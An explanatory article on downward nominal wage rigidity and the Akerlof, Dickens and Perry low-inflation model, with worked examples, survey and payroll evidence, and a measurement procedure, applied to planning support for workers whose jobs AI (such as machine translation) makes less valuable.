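# Wage rigidity and AI job displacement: using the Akerlof, Dickens and Perry model in transition planning

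## Money wages, real wages and why pay cuts are rare

Downward nominal wage rigidity, or wage rigidity for short, is employers' tendency to freeze pay in current dollars when the market would push it down. In 1996 the American economists George Akerlof, William Dickens and George Perry built a model in which this tendency keeps unemployment permanently higher when inflation is very low. If artificial intelligence (AI) makes an occupation's work less valuable, wage rigidity may affect whether employers cut pay or employ fewer people, and so how long the workers might need support.

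Machines have already lowered the value of translators' work. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, compared local labour markets in the United States after Google launched its Translate mobile app, and found that translator employment declined in areas that used the app more. Some freelance rates have also fallen steeply. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a subtitle translator says that one big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video, and cut this to $1.50 when it began sending freelancers machine drafts to correct. That is a 70 per cent drop per minute of video, but the drop per hour of work is probably smaller, since agencies expect correcting to be faster than translating from scratch.

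An employer with translators on staff is in a different position from an agency buying subtitles by the minute. Suppose a publisher employs ten of them at $60,000 a year each, and machine drafts have made their work worth less to the business. The publisher has four choices:

- Cut their pay, which lowers costs at once.
- Freeze their pay and wait while prices and other people's wages rise.
- Hire fewer translators, so that the team shrinks as people leave. Economists call this adjusting on the hiring margin, and its cost falls mostly on people who hoped to enter the occupation.
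- Lay some of them off.

### Three measures of the same wage

The money wage (or nominal wage) is pay in current dollars, here $60,000. The real wage is what that money buys, adjusted for changes in prices. The relative wage is pay in one occupation compared with pay in the rest of the economy. If AI has made translation less valuable than other work, the relative wage of translators has to fall.

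The table covers one year for one of the publisher's translators, assuming that average pay in other jobs also starts at $60,000 and grows 1 per cent faster than prices.

| After one year | 3% pay cut, stable prices | Pay freeze, 3% inflation | Pay freeze, stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money wage | $58,200 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Real wage, in last year's dollars | $58,200 | $58,252 | $60,000 |
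| Average pay in other jobs | $60,600 | $62,418 | $60,600 |
| Relative wage | 96.0% | 96.1% | 99.0% |

The translator's purchasing power after a 3 per cent pay cut with stable prices is within $52 of what it would be after a pay freeze with 3 per cent inflation, and the translator's wage relative to everyone else's is almost the same in both cases. Without inflation, a freeze lowers that relative wage by only 1 per cent in the year.

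### Why a freeze seems fairer than a cut

*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) showed that people object more to a pay cut than to a similar loss of purchasing power through inflation. It used telephone surveys of randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985, in which different people heard contrasting versions of a question. In one version, a company was making a small profit in a town with a recession, substantial unemployment and no inflation, where many people were anxious to work for it. The company cut wages and salaries by 7 per cent, and 62 per cent of the 125 respondents called this unfair. In the other version, inflation was 12 per cent and the company raised pay by only 5 per cent, a real cut of a little over 6 per cent. Only 22 per cent of the 129 respondents called that unfair.

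Kahneman and colleagues explained the gap by arguing that people judge a new wage against their current money wage, so they see a cut as a loss and a small raise as a gain, even when prices have risen faster. The researchers also found that people think a firm is entitled to its usual profit. When a company was making money, 77 per cent of respondents thought it unfair to cut pay by 5 per cent merely because cheaper workers were available, compared with 32 per cent when it was losing money.

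The entitlement belongs to the current worker and does not pass to a replacement. In another scenario, a photocopying shop pays its one employee $9 an hour, and a factory closure then makes similar workers available at $7. Most respondents (83 per cent) thought it unfair to cut the employee's wage to $7, but only 27 per cent objected if the employee left and the owner paid a replacement $7. The entitlement was also weaker when the work changed. When a house painter moved into landscaping, where the going wage was lower, and cut two assistants' wages from $9 to $7, 37 per cent thought it unfair.

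None of these questions was about AI, but two inferences seem reasonable. A firm that uses AI well is likely to be profitable, and respondents were least forgiving of pay cuts at profitable firms. An employer who turns a translating job into a post-editing job might also be able to present the lower rate as the going wage for different work, as the painter did.

Economists have been wary of this kind of evidence. Hogan (1997), then at the Bank of Canada, noted in *What Does Downward Nominal-Wage Rigidity Imply for Monetary Policy?* that it seems to imply "money illusion", meaning that workers overlook what inflation does to their pay. Hogan also warned that answers to hypothetical questions depend on the context respondents imagine and are often a poor guide to behaviour. The warning about hypotheticals is fair, but money illusion in its crude form fits the survey less well, because the question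 stated the 12 per cent inflation rate and most of the second group still accepted the 5 per cent raise.

### What employers told Truman Bewley

During the recession of the early 1990s, the Yale economist Truman Bewley carried out 336 interviews in the Northeast of the United States with company owners and managers, labour leaders, recruiters and people who counselled the unemployed. He chose informants for what they knew, without random sampling, and he calls his conclusions tentative. The employers had strong feelings. One, whom the New Statesman quoted from Bewley's 1999 book on the interviews, said, "Such a thing is just not done."

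The reason they gave was morale. *Insights Gained from Conversations with Labor Market Decision Makers* (Bewley, 2007) reports that by this they meant the willingness to do something extra, make suggestions, help colleagues and work well without supervision, rather than the speed of routine work. Bewley separates two ways in which a pay cut damages morale. The "insult effect" comes from the cut in money pay itself. Employees used to regular raises feel insulted by a cut, even when everyone receives it. The "standard of living effect" comes from having less to spend, and it builds up slowly.

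Inflation lets employers lower real wages without the insult of a cut in money wages, but workers still lose purchasing power. Hogan points out that at 3 per cent inflation a firm can cut real pay by about 6 per cent by freezing money wages for two years. In the experience of Bewley's informants, however, freezes of two years or more could do terrible damage to morale once inflation had made them painful. This limits how much of an adjustment an employer can leave to rising prices.

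Employers preferred layoffs to pay cuts, even though they knew layoffs were worse for the people who lost their jobs. Layoffs "get the misery out the door", while a pay cut leaves resentful employees in the workplace. The best employees also tend to leave first after a pay cut, because they can find other jobs most easily, whereas in a layoff the employer can usually choose to let the least productive go.

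The main reason, though, was that a cut would have saved few jobs. In many of the firms, labour costs were only 5 to 10 per cent of revenue, so a 10 per cent pay cut would have saved at most 1 per cent of revenue, too little to win many new customers. Managers also thought that a cut of more than 15 or 20 per cent would devastate morale. Bewley argues that pay cuts save few jobs whether the threat is falling sales or technical progress. If machine drafts leave the publisher with enough work for only six of its ten translators, paying all ten less does not create work for the other four. Employees would accept a cut when management could show that it would save many jobs, for example by keeping a plant open, and most of the cuts Bewley found were of this kind.

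Bewley found that firms keep their pay rates in a fixed order, which he calls the internal pay structure, because employees compare themselves with one another. When skills were scarce, firms sometimes raised pay for those skills quickly and by a lot. But Bewley never heard of a firm cutting pay only for a type of labour in surplus. Cuts applied to everyone or to the higher ranks. AI affects some occupations in a firm far more than others, so adjusting pay to demand would require cutting pay for those occupations alone, which these employers did not do.

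In full-time, long-term jobs, the internal pay structure kept pay for new hires up even when many applicants would have taken less. In part-time and short-term jobs, such as those on supermarket floors, starting pay fell readily when work was scarce. Pay for temporary labour was set almost as in an auction. Freelance subtitling looks much more like temporary labour than like the publisher's salaried jobs, which may be why its rates could drop by 70 per cent. Such drops are not evidence that salaries can fall in the same way.

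Not all the evidence supports the morale explanation. The University of Auckland's *How do pay cuts and layoffs affect morale and productivity?* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which the researchers expected workers to put in less effort after a pay cut. Effort was no lower than after layoffs, and participants coordinated more successfully after either one. The researchers suggest that a cut may hurt morale while also focusing people on their payoff. The result is a reason not to assume that pay cuts automatically damage morale. But participants in an experiment have no history of raises and no colleagues to complain to, and Bewley's employers worried about both.

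### Workers' resistance and firms' reluctance

Bewley places the opposition to pay cuts first with owners and top managers, who never propose one because they expect a bad reaction. In *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin*, Davis and Krolikowski (2025) surveyed Americans receiving unemployment insurance to test whether workers would refuse a cut. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Pay cuts versus layoffs*, 60 per cent of those on permanent layoff said they would have taken a 5 per cent cut to keep their job for another year. More than half would have taken 10 per cent, and a third would have taken 25 per cent. Yet employers and workers had hardly ever discussed a cut as an alternative to the layoff.

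Some workers do resist pay cuts. In the 2023 version of the study, Davis and Krolikowski reported that 38 per cent of the permanently laid-off people who turned down the hypothetical cut found it insulting, and half said they had better options elsewhere. When asked why no cut had come up, 16 per cent of the job losers mentioned morale or the risk of losing the best workers, and 39 per cent thought a cut would not have saved their job.

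These answers came from people who already knew they had lost their jobs, which makes a pay cut easier to accept. They are also compatible with what Bewley heard. The workers willing to take less are those about to lose their jobs, while an employer who has to cut everyone's pay to preserve the internal pay structure must consider the larger number who would have stayed anyway.

Davis and Krolikowski estimate that in roughly a quarter of the layoffs in their sample, both worker and employer would have been better off continuing at some lower wage. *Why Firms Lay Off Workers instead of Cutting Wages*, by Bertheau, Kudlyak and colleagues, uses a large survey of employers in Denmark, linked to administrative records. Most of the firms were able to cut pay but chose not to. Of those that had laid people off, 73 per cent agreed that a pay cut would not have saved the jobs. Bertheau and colleagues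 estimate that pay cuts could, even in principle, have replaced at most 23 per cent of layoffs.

The two estimates measure different things in different countries, so they may be close partly by chance. Both suggest that most layoffs would have gone ahead even if pay had been fully flexible. This counts against any theory in which firms lay off workers because they cannot cut their pay, as Bertheau and colleagues also conclude. The estimates are weaker evidence about hiring, where a firm that finds translators too expensive at the current salary can leave a post empty.

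### Tobin's case for a little inflation

The link from pay in one firm to inflation in the whole economy goes back to James Tobin's presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1972. Demand is always moving from some parts of the economy to others. Employers bid wages up where workers are scarce, but money wages stay the same where there are too many workers. If prices are stable, relative pay in the shrinking parts can fall only very slowly, and people there remain out of work. With some inflation, pay in the shrinking parts falls behind as workers elsewhere get raises, without anyone taking a cut. Tobin concluded that moderate inflation allows a lasting increase in employment.

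Kahneman and colleagues also predicted from their survey that real wages would adjust substantially more in inflationary periods than when prices are stable. Hogan doubted that the pattern would last, because firms might become more willing to cut pay if inflation fell to zero and freezes no longer reduced real wages. The rigidity that economists observe at 3 per cent inflation could then fade. Akerlof, Perry and Dickens (1996), in *Low Inflation or No Inflation*, thought this unlikely because resistance to pay cuts seems to have grown in the later 1930s, after several years of falling prices. Their model of the same year quantified Tobin's conjecture.

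People planning support for workers in an AI-exposed occupation need to know how quickly its relative wage can fall through freezes and inflation, how much employers will adjust through hiring and layoffs in the meantime, and therefore how long help should last. Tobin, Bewley, Akerlof, Dickens and Perry were writing about recessions and shifts in demand, so applying their work to AI is an inference. Bewley's remark about technical progress is a reason for caution, since some of the jobs that AI threatens would probably disappear even if pay could fall freely.

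## How Akerlof, Dickens and Perry get lasting unemployment from low inflation

*The Macroeconomics of Low Inflation* (Akerlof, Dickens and Perry, 1996) presents a model in which the "natural rate" of unemployment rises as inflation approaches zero, so very low inflation causes lasting unemployment. The natural rate is the level of unemployment at which inflation holds steady. Inflation speeds up when unemployment is below that level and slows down when unemployment is above it. In the mid-1990s, the standard model treated the natural rate as the same at any level of inflation. Most economists therefore thought that bringing inflation down would raise unemployment for only a few years, and many of them wanted central banks to aim for zero inflation.

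### From uneven shocks to higher unemployment

In 1996, Akerlof and colleagues simulated an economy of thousands of firms, each with its own random changes in demand and costs. In any simulated year, some firms want to expand while others want to shrink, even if the economy as a whole is growing. Hogan's real examples of such shocks are changes in consumer tastes, the arrival of foreign competitors and the discovery of cheaper production methods. Machine translation would be a shock of this kind to a translation firm.

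Firms and workers then bargain over pay. The notional wage is the wage they would agree on if nobody resisted money-wage cuts. It depends on how profitable the firm is, so it rises at lucky firms and can fall at unlucky ones. It also depends on unemployment across the economy, because workers settle for less when other jobs are hard to find. Bargaining keeps wages above the level at which everyone who wanted a job could find one, so the model has some unemployment even when inflation is high.

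The firm pays the notional wage if it is higher than last year's money wage. If it is lower, the firm freezes pay, and last year's wage becomes a binding floor. But a firm that has made little or no profit for a long time may cut pay to stay in business, as Hogan explains.

The unlucky firms freeze pay instead of cutting it, while the lucky ones still pay their notional wage, so the average wage is above the average notional wage. The percentage gap is the wage wedge, S(π), where π is the inflation rate. Higher inflation shrinks the wedge because fewer firms need to cut money wages to reach their notional wage.

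The wedge raises unemployment partly because firms with frozen pay employ fewer people, but it also works through prices. Firms set prices by adding a markup to their labour costs, so if the wedge raises those costs, prices rise faster than people expected and inflation speeds up. Inflation can stay low only if unemployment is high enough to offset this pressure, so a central bank with a low inflation target has to keep monetary policy tight. Fortin (2013), in *The Macroeconomics of Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity*, points out that the bank would have to do this even if the firms with frozen pay cut no jobs. The extra unemployment can therefore occur anywhere in the economy, including in occupations whose own pay is fully flexible.

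### The 2007 formula

In 2007 Akerlof and Dickens, in *Unfinished Business in the Macroeconomics of Low Inflation*, put the argument into a few lines of algebra. The real wage that firms and workers expect is the notional real wage plus the wedge:

w − pᵉ = a − bu + S(π)

Here w is the money wage and pᵉ the expected price level (both in logarithms), u is the unemployment rate, and a and b are constants. Adding the firms' markup and the productivity of their workers gives an equation for prices:

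p − pᵉ = G − (b + α)u + S(π)

In the long run people expect the prices that actually come about, so the left side is zero. Solving for unemployment gives

u(π) = H + S(π)/(b + α)

which is the same as [G + S(π)]/(b + α). The symbols mean the following:

- u(π) is the unemployment rate that keeps inflation steady at π.
- S(π) is the wage wedge, in per cent.
- b is the percentage by which notional real wages fall when unemployment rises by one point.
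- α is the percentage by which the output of an additional worker rises when unemployment rises by one point. With fewer people using the same equipment, each additional one tends to add more.
- H is the unemployment rate that would remain without any wedge. It equals G/(b + α), where G collects the constants of the wage and price equations.

The sum b + α is also the slope of the short-run Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment when expectations do not change. Akerlof and Dickens use the conventional American estimate of about one half, so an additional point of unemployment lowers inflation by half a point. A wedge of 1 per cent raises prices by 1 per cent relative to expectations, and offsetting that takes two points of unemployment, which is why they multiply the wedge by 2.

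A more obvious calculation would multiply the wedge by the elasticity of labour demand, which is the percentage by which employment falls when wages rise by 1 per cent. This elasticity ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 in studies of firms and industries, according to a survey by the economist Daniel Hamermesh that Akerlof and Dickens cite. By this calculation, the effect on unemployment could be as little as a tenth of what the Phillips curve implies.

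Akerlof and Dickens argue that this is the wrong number for the whole economy, because the studies measure what happens when wages rise at one firm while total income and other wages stay the same. The wedge raises average wages across the economy. When one firm cuts its output, people have less to spend at other firms, which then cut their output too. Akerlof and Dickens calculate an economy-wide elasticity of 4 if the capital stock is fixed and a quarter of national income goes to the owners of capital. If firms can get any amount of capital at a given cost, the elasticity has no upper limit.

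They support a high elasticity with evidence from immigration. Rachel Friedberg and Jennifer Hunt surveyed such episodes and concluded that a 10 per cent increase in the labour force goes with a fall of at most 1 per cent in native workers' wages, so employers seem able to absorb many more workers without a large drop in pay. But Akerlof and Dickens acknowledge that the multiplier would be zero, rather than 2, in the extreme case where capital is fixed and firms cannot substitute it for labour at all.

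The multiplier also applies to the economy as a whole, so it can't be used to conclude that salaries 5 per cent too high put 10 per cent of translators out of work. For a single occupation, the elasticity for firms or industries is closer to what a planner needs. AI could make that elasticity larger than in Hamermesh's studies if it makes people whose pay does not fall easier to replace.

### A worked example

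Suppose that firms' notional wage changes in one year follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Productivity grows by 1 per cent, so the mean notional change is π + 1, and no firm ever cuts money wages. These numbers are only illustrative. Fortin gives a formula for the average wage change under such a floor, and subtracting the mean notional change, m, leaves the wedge:

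S = σφ(m/σ) − m[1 − Φ(m/σ)]

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is the share of the distribution below a given point, so 1 − Φ(m/σ) is the share of firms whose notional wage has fallen.

At 3 per cent inflation, m is 4 and m/σ is 1, so the wedge is 4 × 0.242 − 4 × 0.159, or about 0.33 per cent. At zero inflation, m is 1 and the wedge is 4 × 0.387 − 1 × 0.401, or about 1.15 per cent. The difference is 0.81, and applying the multiplier of 2 gives about 1.6 percentage points of unemployment.

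| Inflation | Share of firms that would cut pay | Wedge, S(π) | Unemployment compared with 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 0.12% | 0.4 points lower |
| 3% | 16% | 0.33% | – |
| 2% | 23% | 0.52% | 0.4 points higher |
| 1% | 31% | 0.79% | 0.9 points higher |
| 0% | 40% | 1.15% | 1.6 points higher |

Each one-point cut in inflation raises unemployment by more as inflation nears zero. Going from 3 to 2 per cent inflation adds 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate, and going from 1 per cent to zero adds 0.7.

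The result depends heavily on how much wage changes differ between firms. Fortin reports an average standard deviation of 7.7 points from the International Wage Flexibility Project, which studied 16 countries. That figure raises the effect from 1.6 points to 2.2. Allan Crawford and Geoff Wright studied large Canadian union contracts and found a standard deviation of only 2.2 points in 1999, which would lower the effect to 0.9.

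The rise in unemployment depends just as much on how often employers avoid pay cuts. The same international project estimated that wage rigidity prevents 28 per cent of the cuts that would otherwise happen. If that estimate is right and the standard deviation is 4, unemployment rises by less than half a percentage point. Much of the rise in the example therefore comes from assuming that no firm ever cuts pay.

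But the example ignores earlier years. A firm that freezes pay this year starts the next year with a wage that is already too high, so each year's wedge in the original model feeds into the next. Hogan and Pichette (2000), in *Some Explorations, Using Canadian Data, of the S-Variable*, set out the two equations. Roughly, firms bring last year's wedge into the new year, inflation and productivity growth reduce it, and then new shocks arrive and the floor binds again.

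Repeating the example in this way until the wedge settles gives about 0.4 per cent at 3 per cent inflation and about 2.4 per cent at zero. The carry-over hardly matters at moderate inflation, as Akerlof and Dickens also found, but it more than doubles the wedge when prices are stable. It would raise the effect on unemployment to about 4 points, which is more than Akerlof, Dickens and Perry thought likely. The example shows how the mechanism works, but its estimate of the effect on unemployment can range from half a point to 4 points, depending on assumptions that are hard to check.

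### What the authors found

The 1996 benchmark simulation allowed some pay cuts for continuing workers. Akerlof and Dickens report that unemployment in it rises by 1.5 percentage points when inflation falls permanently from 2 per cent to zero. An equation fitted to American time-series data gave a rise of 2.6 points for the same change. Akerlof and colleagues' best estimate for a fall from 3 per cent to zero was a rise of 1 to 3 points. They ran thousands of simulations, and only a few extreme assumptions produced a smaller effect.

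Akerlof, Dickens and Perry's fitted equation predicted post-war American inflation only marginally better than the standard model did. This did not surprise them, because inflation had mostly been too high for wage floors to matter much. For a harder test, they applied the equation, as estimated on post-war data, to the Great Depression. Unemployment was so high throughout the 1930s that the standard model predicts ever faster deflation, but prices stopped falling after a few years and then rose. Their equation followed the actual path of prices closely.

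Hogan and Pichette gave good reasons to discount this back-cast. They repeated the exercise with Canadian data, estimating both models on 1956–1989 and using them to predict inflation in 1929–1942. When they fed each year's prediction into the next one, as in the original back-cast, the wage-rigidity model had a typical error of 3.2 percentage points, against 18 for the standard model. When they gave both models the previous year's actual inflation instead, the wage-rigidity model did worse, with an error of 5.6 points against 4.6. Its advantage in the first test seems to come from the way S is calculated. S rises when past inflation is low, which stops early errors from compounding.

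Hogan and Pichette then created artificial data for two economies, one in which money wages could never fall and one in which they were completely flexible. The method produced almost the same wedge for both. This is a serious problem because a test of wage rigidity should detect whether wages are rigid. In *Comments on Charles Wyplosz Paper*, Dickens (2000) conceded much of the point. He wrote that the estimates "do little to verify" how inflation and unemployment are related, because the authors had assumed the relationship when they chose their equations.

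*Heterogeneous Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity* (Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2023) uses a similar idea, letting the degree of rigidity differ between kinds of labour. In its model, wage growth responds strongly to unemployment when unemployment is low and only weakly when it is high, which matches US data from the past 40 years. This gives the general approach some support but does not confirm the 1996 estimates.

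*Near Rational Wage and Price Setting and the Long Run Phillips Curve* (Akerlof, Perry and Dickens, 2000) gives a second reason to avoid zero inflation. It starts from the observation that people pay little attention to inflation when it is low. Some firms then raise pay by slightly less than they would if they fully allowed for inflation, and because labour is a little cheaper, they employ more people. As inflation rises, ignoring it becomes expensive and these firms begin to account for it fully. Most of the estimates put the lowest unemployment at an inflation rate between 1.5 and 3 per cent, where unemployment is 0.5 to 3 percentage points below the natural rate. Above that range unemployment goes back up, whereas in the 1996 model more inflation never raises it. The 2000 model does not need any firm to want a pay cut, so it is of little help in analysing an occupation whose work AI has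 made less valuable.

### One shock or a continuing flow

Akerlof and colleagues say the effect is permanent because the economy is turbulent, so there are always some firms that would like to cut real wages. A single shock would not have a permanent effect. Suppose machine drafts lower the notional wage of the publisher's translators once, by 10 per cent, with no further shocks. The publisher freezes their pay. Inflation and productivity growth then raise the notional money wage each year until it catches up with the frozen one, and after that the floor no longer binds.

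Hogan makes the same point about firms. A wage floor affects a firm only until it recovers, closes or reorganises its pay. Unemployment in the model stays high because other firms run into trouble as this happens. The people who are unemployed change too, so "permanent unemployment" here means a permanently higher rate.

AI might lower the value of an occupation's work once, or keep lowering it for years as the tools improve. In *Long-Run Unemployment at Low Inflation*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the 1996 model applies more strongly where workers' productivity keeps falling, because their real wages have to fall every year. He was writing about low-skilled workers, but the same reasoning holds for any occupation in steady decline. A planner who treats a continuing decline as a single shock would underestimate how long the adjustment will take.

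AI could make the wedge larger or smaller for the economy as a whole. If AI makes firms' fortunes diverge more, more firms will want to cut pay. In the worked example at 2 per cent inflation, raising the standard deviation from 4 to 5 adds about 0.6 points of unemployment. But AI might also speed up productivity growth, which raises notional wages and so relaxes wage floors as inflation does. An additional percentage point of productivity growth, with the standard deviation still at 4, lowers unemployment by about 0.4 points. If both happen, unemployment rises by only 0.15 points.

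### Five links that all have to hold

Hogan breaks the case against very low inflation into five claims:

1. Employers rarely cut money wages.
2. As a result, average real wages are higher when inflation is low.
3. These higher real wages raise unemployment.
4. The additional unemployment makes people worse off.
5. The other benefits of low inflation do not outweigh this cost.

Akerlof, Dickens and Perry argue that pay cuts are rare, so they had to explain why several studies in the 1990s had found many. Those studies mostly calculated wage changes from what people reported in two surveys a year apart. A worker who earned $20 an hour in both years, but reported $20 and then $19.50, would appear to have taken a pay cut. Akerlof and colleagues cite a check by John Shea of the University of Maryland, who matched some respondents to their union contracts. The survey answers implied that 21 per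 cent had taken a cut, while the contracts showed a cut for only 1.3 per cent.

Such mistakes also distort estimates of the wedge. Akerlof and Dickens explain that a common method assumes wage changes would be symmetric around the middle if pay were flexible, then counts the missing cuts. False cuts make fewer appear to be missing, so the method underestimates rigidity. This explanation is convincing, particularly because employers' records from the time are consistent with it. In 1962, with inflation at about 1 per cent, 47 per cent of production workers in non-union manufacturing firms got no general raise, yet fewer than one in a thousand worked for firms that made general pay cuts.

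But rigidity might fade if inflation stayed at zero, as Hogan suspected and as Laurence Ball and N. Gregory Mankiw had suggested in 1994. In *Robustness and real consequences of nominal wage rigidity*, Fehr and Goette (2005) tested this idea on Switzerland in the 1990s, when wage growth was low, and found that rigidity persisted. Fortin adds that, of the large private-sector union contracts in Canada that gave no first-year raise between 1982 and 2012, 86 per cent froze wages rather than cut them, and this share did not decline after inflation came down. This is fairly strong evidence that rigidity does not fade quickly, although those union contracts cover only about 7 per cent of Canada's private-sector workers.

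Some employers freeze pay because a very small raise isn't worth the time and effort of changing it, not because they are avoiding a cut. Crawford and Wright estimated that this happens with raises of up to about 0.6 per cent. Fortin calculates that allowing for these freezes would change average wage growth by less than 0.025 of a percentage point, so they can be ignored here.

**Do wage floors raise average pay?** Elsby (2006), in *Evaluating the Economic Significance of Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity*, made what is probably the most important objection to the model. He accepted that cuts damage productivity, as Bewley's employers believed, and asked what a sensible firm would do about it. If a raise is hard to reverse, the firm will be careful about giving one in the first place. And if it could not cut pay last year, its wages are already high, so it needs a smaller raise this year. Firms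 therefore hold back raises as well as cuts. (Hogan had suggested something similar, describing the wage floor as a kind of insurance that workers pay for by accepting smaller raises in good years.)

Elsby found this pattern in American and British data. When inflation was low, both large real raises and real cuts were smaller. Wage rigidity appears to add as much as 1.5 percentage points to average real wage growth if the smaller raises are ignored, but at most 0.15 points once they are counted. He concluded that zero inflation was unlikely to lower employment by more than 0.25 of a percentage point, far less than Akerlof, Dickens and Perry had estimated.

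Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Elsby's 0.15 points refer to wage growth. In the 1996 model, real wages also grow in line with productivity in the long run, but they stay a constant percentage above notional wages, so a small effect on growth does not rule out a large wedge. Elsby notes that the 1996 model already includes smaller raises at firms whose wages are too high from earlier years. The model leaves out firms' caution about future cuts, which would make the wedge smaller. Elsby's evidence is a good reason to treat the range of 1 to 3 points as too high, or at least as the upper part of what is plausible.

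The objection is weaker for an occupation in steady decline. A firm can limit raises in good years to prepare for bad ones, but the publisher may have no good years left in which to limit its translators' raises. It could give smaller raises to other staff, which would limit its total wage bill but wouldn't make translators cheaper relative to everyone else.

Hogan argues that each firm's wage floor binds only for a while, so the model works only if firms reduce employment during that time. Many firms instead keep more people than they need in a downturn, because laying them off and later training new ones would cost more. In jobs with high turnover, higher pay might even raise employment for a time by making vacancies easier to fill. Fortin's point about central banks partly answers this objection, since the pressure on prices remains even if these firms keep all their workers.

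Firms have a reason to keep workers if they expect demand to recover. An employer who thinks that AI has permanently replaced part of the work has much less reason to keep them. Hogan's doubt is therefore weaker for AI than for an ordinary recession, at least once employers are confident that the change will last.

**How bad is the additional unemployment?** Hogan's last two claims concern whether a country should choose a higher inflation rate. For instance, he mentions that people who overlook inflation may save too little for retirement. People planning support for displaced workers don't set the inflation rate, so they can leave that debate to central banks.

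How long people stay unemployed matters much more to a planner. Hogan compares two imaginary economies, each with 10 per cent unemployment. In one, everybody is out of work for short periods that add up to a tenth of their working lives. In the other, a tenth of the workforce never works at all. The social costs are far higher in the second.

The 1996 model does not establish whether the additional unemployment consists of short spells or long ones. Wage floors destroy more jobs at struggling firms but also help competitors expand and hire, so people lose jobs more often and may or may not take longer to find new ones. Even if the estimate of 1 to 3 points were exactly right, a planner could not use it to determine whether a displaced translator needs support for six months or three years.

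## Measuring how rigid pay is in an occupation

Before estimating how long translators might need support, a planner has to find out whether translators' employers are holding pay above the notional wage. Payroll records are the best evidence, but studies that use them can seem to contradict each other. In the United States, about 2 per cent of job-stayers take a pay cut in a given year according to one set of records, and more than 20 per cent according to another. Much of the gap arises because the studies define pay differently.

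### A procedure for one occupation

1. Use payroll records, or employers' returns based on them. Workers' own reports contain mistakes that look like pay cuts, as Akerlof, Dickens and Perry pointed out in 1996.
2. Separate base pay, meaning the hourly rate or contracted salary, from bonuses, commission and overtime. Record hours as well.
3. Separate job-stayers from new hires, and leave out anyone whose role changed during the year.
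4. Plot the percentage change in each job-stayer's base pay from one year to the next.
5. Count the freezes and the cuts.
6. Compare the number of cuts with the number to expect if pay were flexible.

The last step is the hardest because nobody can observe notional wages. The usual solution is to assume that notional pay changes are symmetric around the median, as Akerlof and Dickens described. Suppose that 1,000 call-centre workers keep the same job for a year, the median raise is 3 per cent, and 160 of them get more than 6 per cent. By symmetry, another 160 should take pay cuts. If only 40 do, rigidity has prevented 120 of the 160 expected cuts, or 75 per cent.

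Estimates for real workforces are much lower. The International Wage Flexibility Project's figure was 28 per cent. The economists Gabriel Ehrlich and Joshua Montes found 27.1 per cent using records that link workers to their employers, according to Marginal Revolution's *How sticky are wages in nominal terms?* (2024). But the standard deviation across workplaces was 19.2 percentage points, so a planner shouldn't assume the average applies to any particular employer.

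Ehrlich and Montes also estimated how wage rigidity affects staffing. In a workplace with average rigidity, the layoff rate is 3.3 percentage points higher than it would be without rigidity, the hiring rate is 2 points lower, and the quit rate is 7.4 points lower. Because fewer people quit, an employer who hopes to respond to AI by shrinking a team through departures may have to wait longer if frozen pay is still better than what people could get elsewhere.

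The symmetry assumption is least reliable where AI has already lowered the value of most people's work. If more than half of workers have their pay frozen, the median raise is zero, and the method cannot detect that the median notional change is negative. A planner could instead take the spread of pay changes from the years before AI affected the occupation and shift it down. If notional raises average 3 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points, employers would want to cut pay for 23 per cent of workers. If AI lowers the average by 4 points, they would want to cut it for 60 per cent. The planner has to guess the size of that shift, so it's worth trying several values.

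Firms that expect to be unable to cut pay also give smaller raises, as Elsby argued. *The Extent of Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity* (Schaefer and Singleton, 2021) found this in British data for 2006–2018. When inflation was one percentage point higher, real pay growth at the 90th percentile was 0.8 points higher for salaried workers and 1.6 points higher for hourly workers. If pay were flexible, inflation should not affect real raises. Because rigidity makes the largest raises smaller, the symmetry method, which uses those raises to estimate how many cuts are missing, will tend to underestimate rigidity.

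### Why payroll studies disagree

*Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments* (Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz, 2019) uses records from ADP, which handled payroll for about one in eight American workers between 2008 and 2016. The records list each person's contracted pay rate, so the researchers did not have to estimate it by dividing earnings by hours. They studied firms with more than 50 employees and weighted the results to match the national mix of firm sizes and industries. Only 2.4 per cent of workers who stayed in their jobs took a cut in base pay over a year, and about a third had no change.

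Elsby and Solon (2019), in *How Prevalent Is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They reviewed 12 sources of payroll records and pay slips from 11 countries. When inflation was low, typically 15 to 25 per cent of job-stayers took a pay cut, and fewer than 8 per cent had their pay frozen. In Ireland, where the recession after 2008 was severe and prices fell, half of job-stayers took a cut in 2009–2010. Portugal was the clearest exception, because its law prohibits cuts in money wages, and as many as three-quarters of job-stayers there had their pay frozen during the same recession.

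Most of these sources record earnings that include bonuses, and several have no data on hours. The American evidence in the review comes from Washington State, where employers report quarterly earnings and hours. To check whether overtime explained the pay cuts, researchers looked only at people who seemed to work exactly 40 hours every week, and found that at least 14.5 per cent of them still took a cut. Kurmann and McEntarfer's *Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity in the United States* similarly reports that about 20 per cent of job-stayers in one large state took a cut in hourly earnings before the recession. Overtime is evidently not the main reason for the cuts, but both sets of figures include bonuses and commission.

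Schaefer and Singleton's data contain several measures of pay for the same British workers, which helps to show how the choice of measure affects apparent pay rigidity. Employers who pay monthly but record weekly hours have to multiply the hours by 4.348 and round the result. Rounding differently from one year to the next makes hourly pay appear to change when it has not. Treating changes of less than about half a per cent as freezes more than doubles the number of freezes. Counting only basic pay then removes many of the remaining cuts.

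| Workers and measure of pay | Freezes | Cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State: all earnings per hour (Elsby and Solon) | 2.5–7.7% | 20.6–33.1% |
| Britain: earnings per hour without overtime, every change counted (Schaefer and Singleton) | 6.8% | 21.0% |
| Britain: the same, tiny changes counted as freezes | 14.6% | 16.3% |
| Britain: basic pay, salaried | 16.7% | 11.4% |
| Britain: basic pay, hourly | 20.7% | 4.1% |
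| United States: base pay, salaried (Grigsby and colleagues) | 35% | 3.6% |
| United States: base pay, hourly | 33% | 1.8% |

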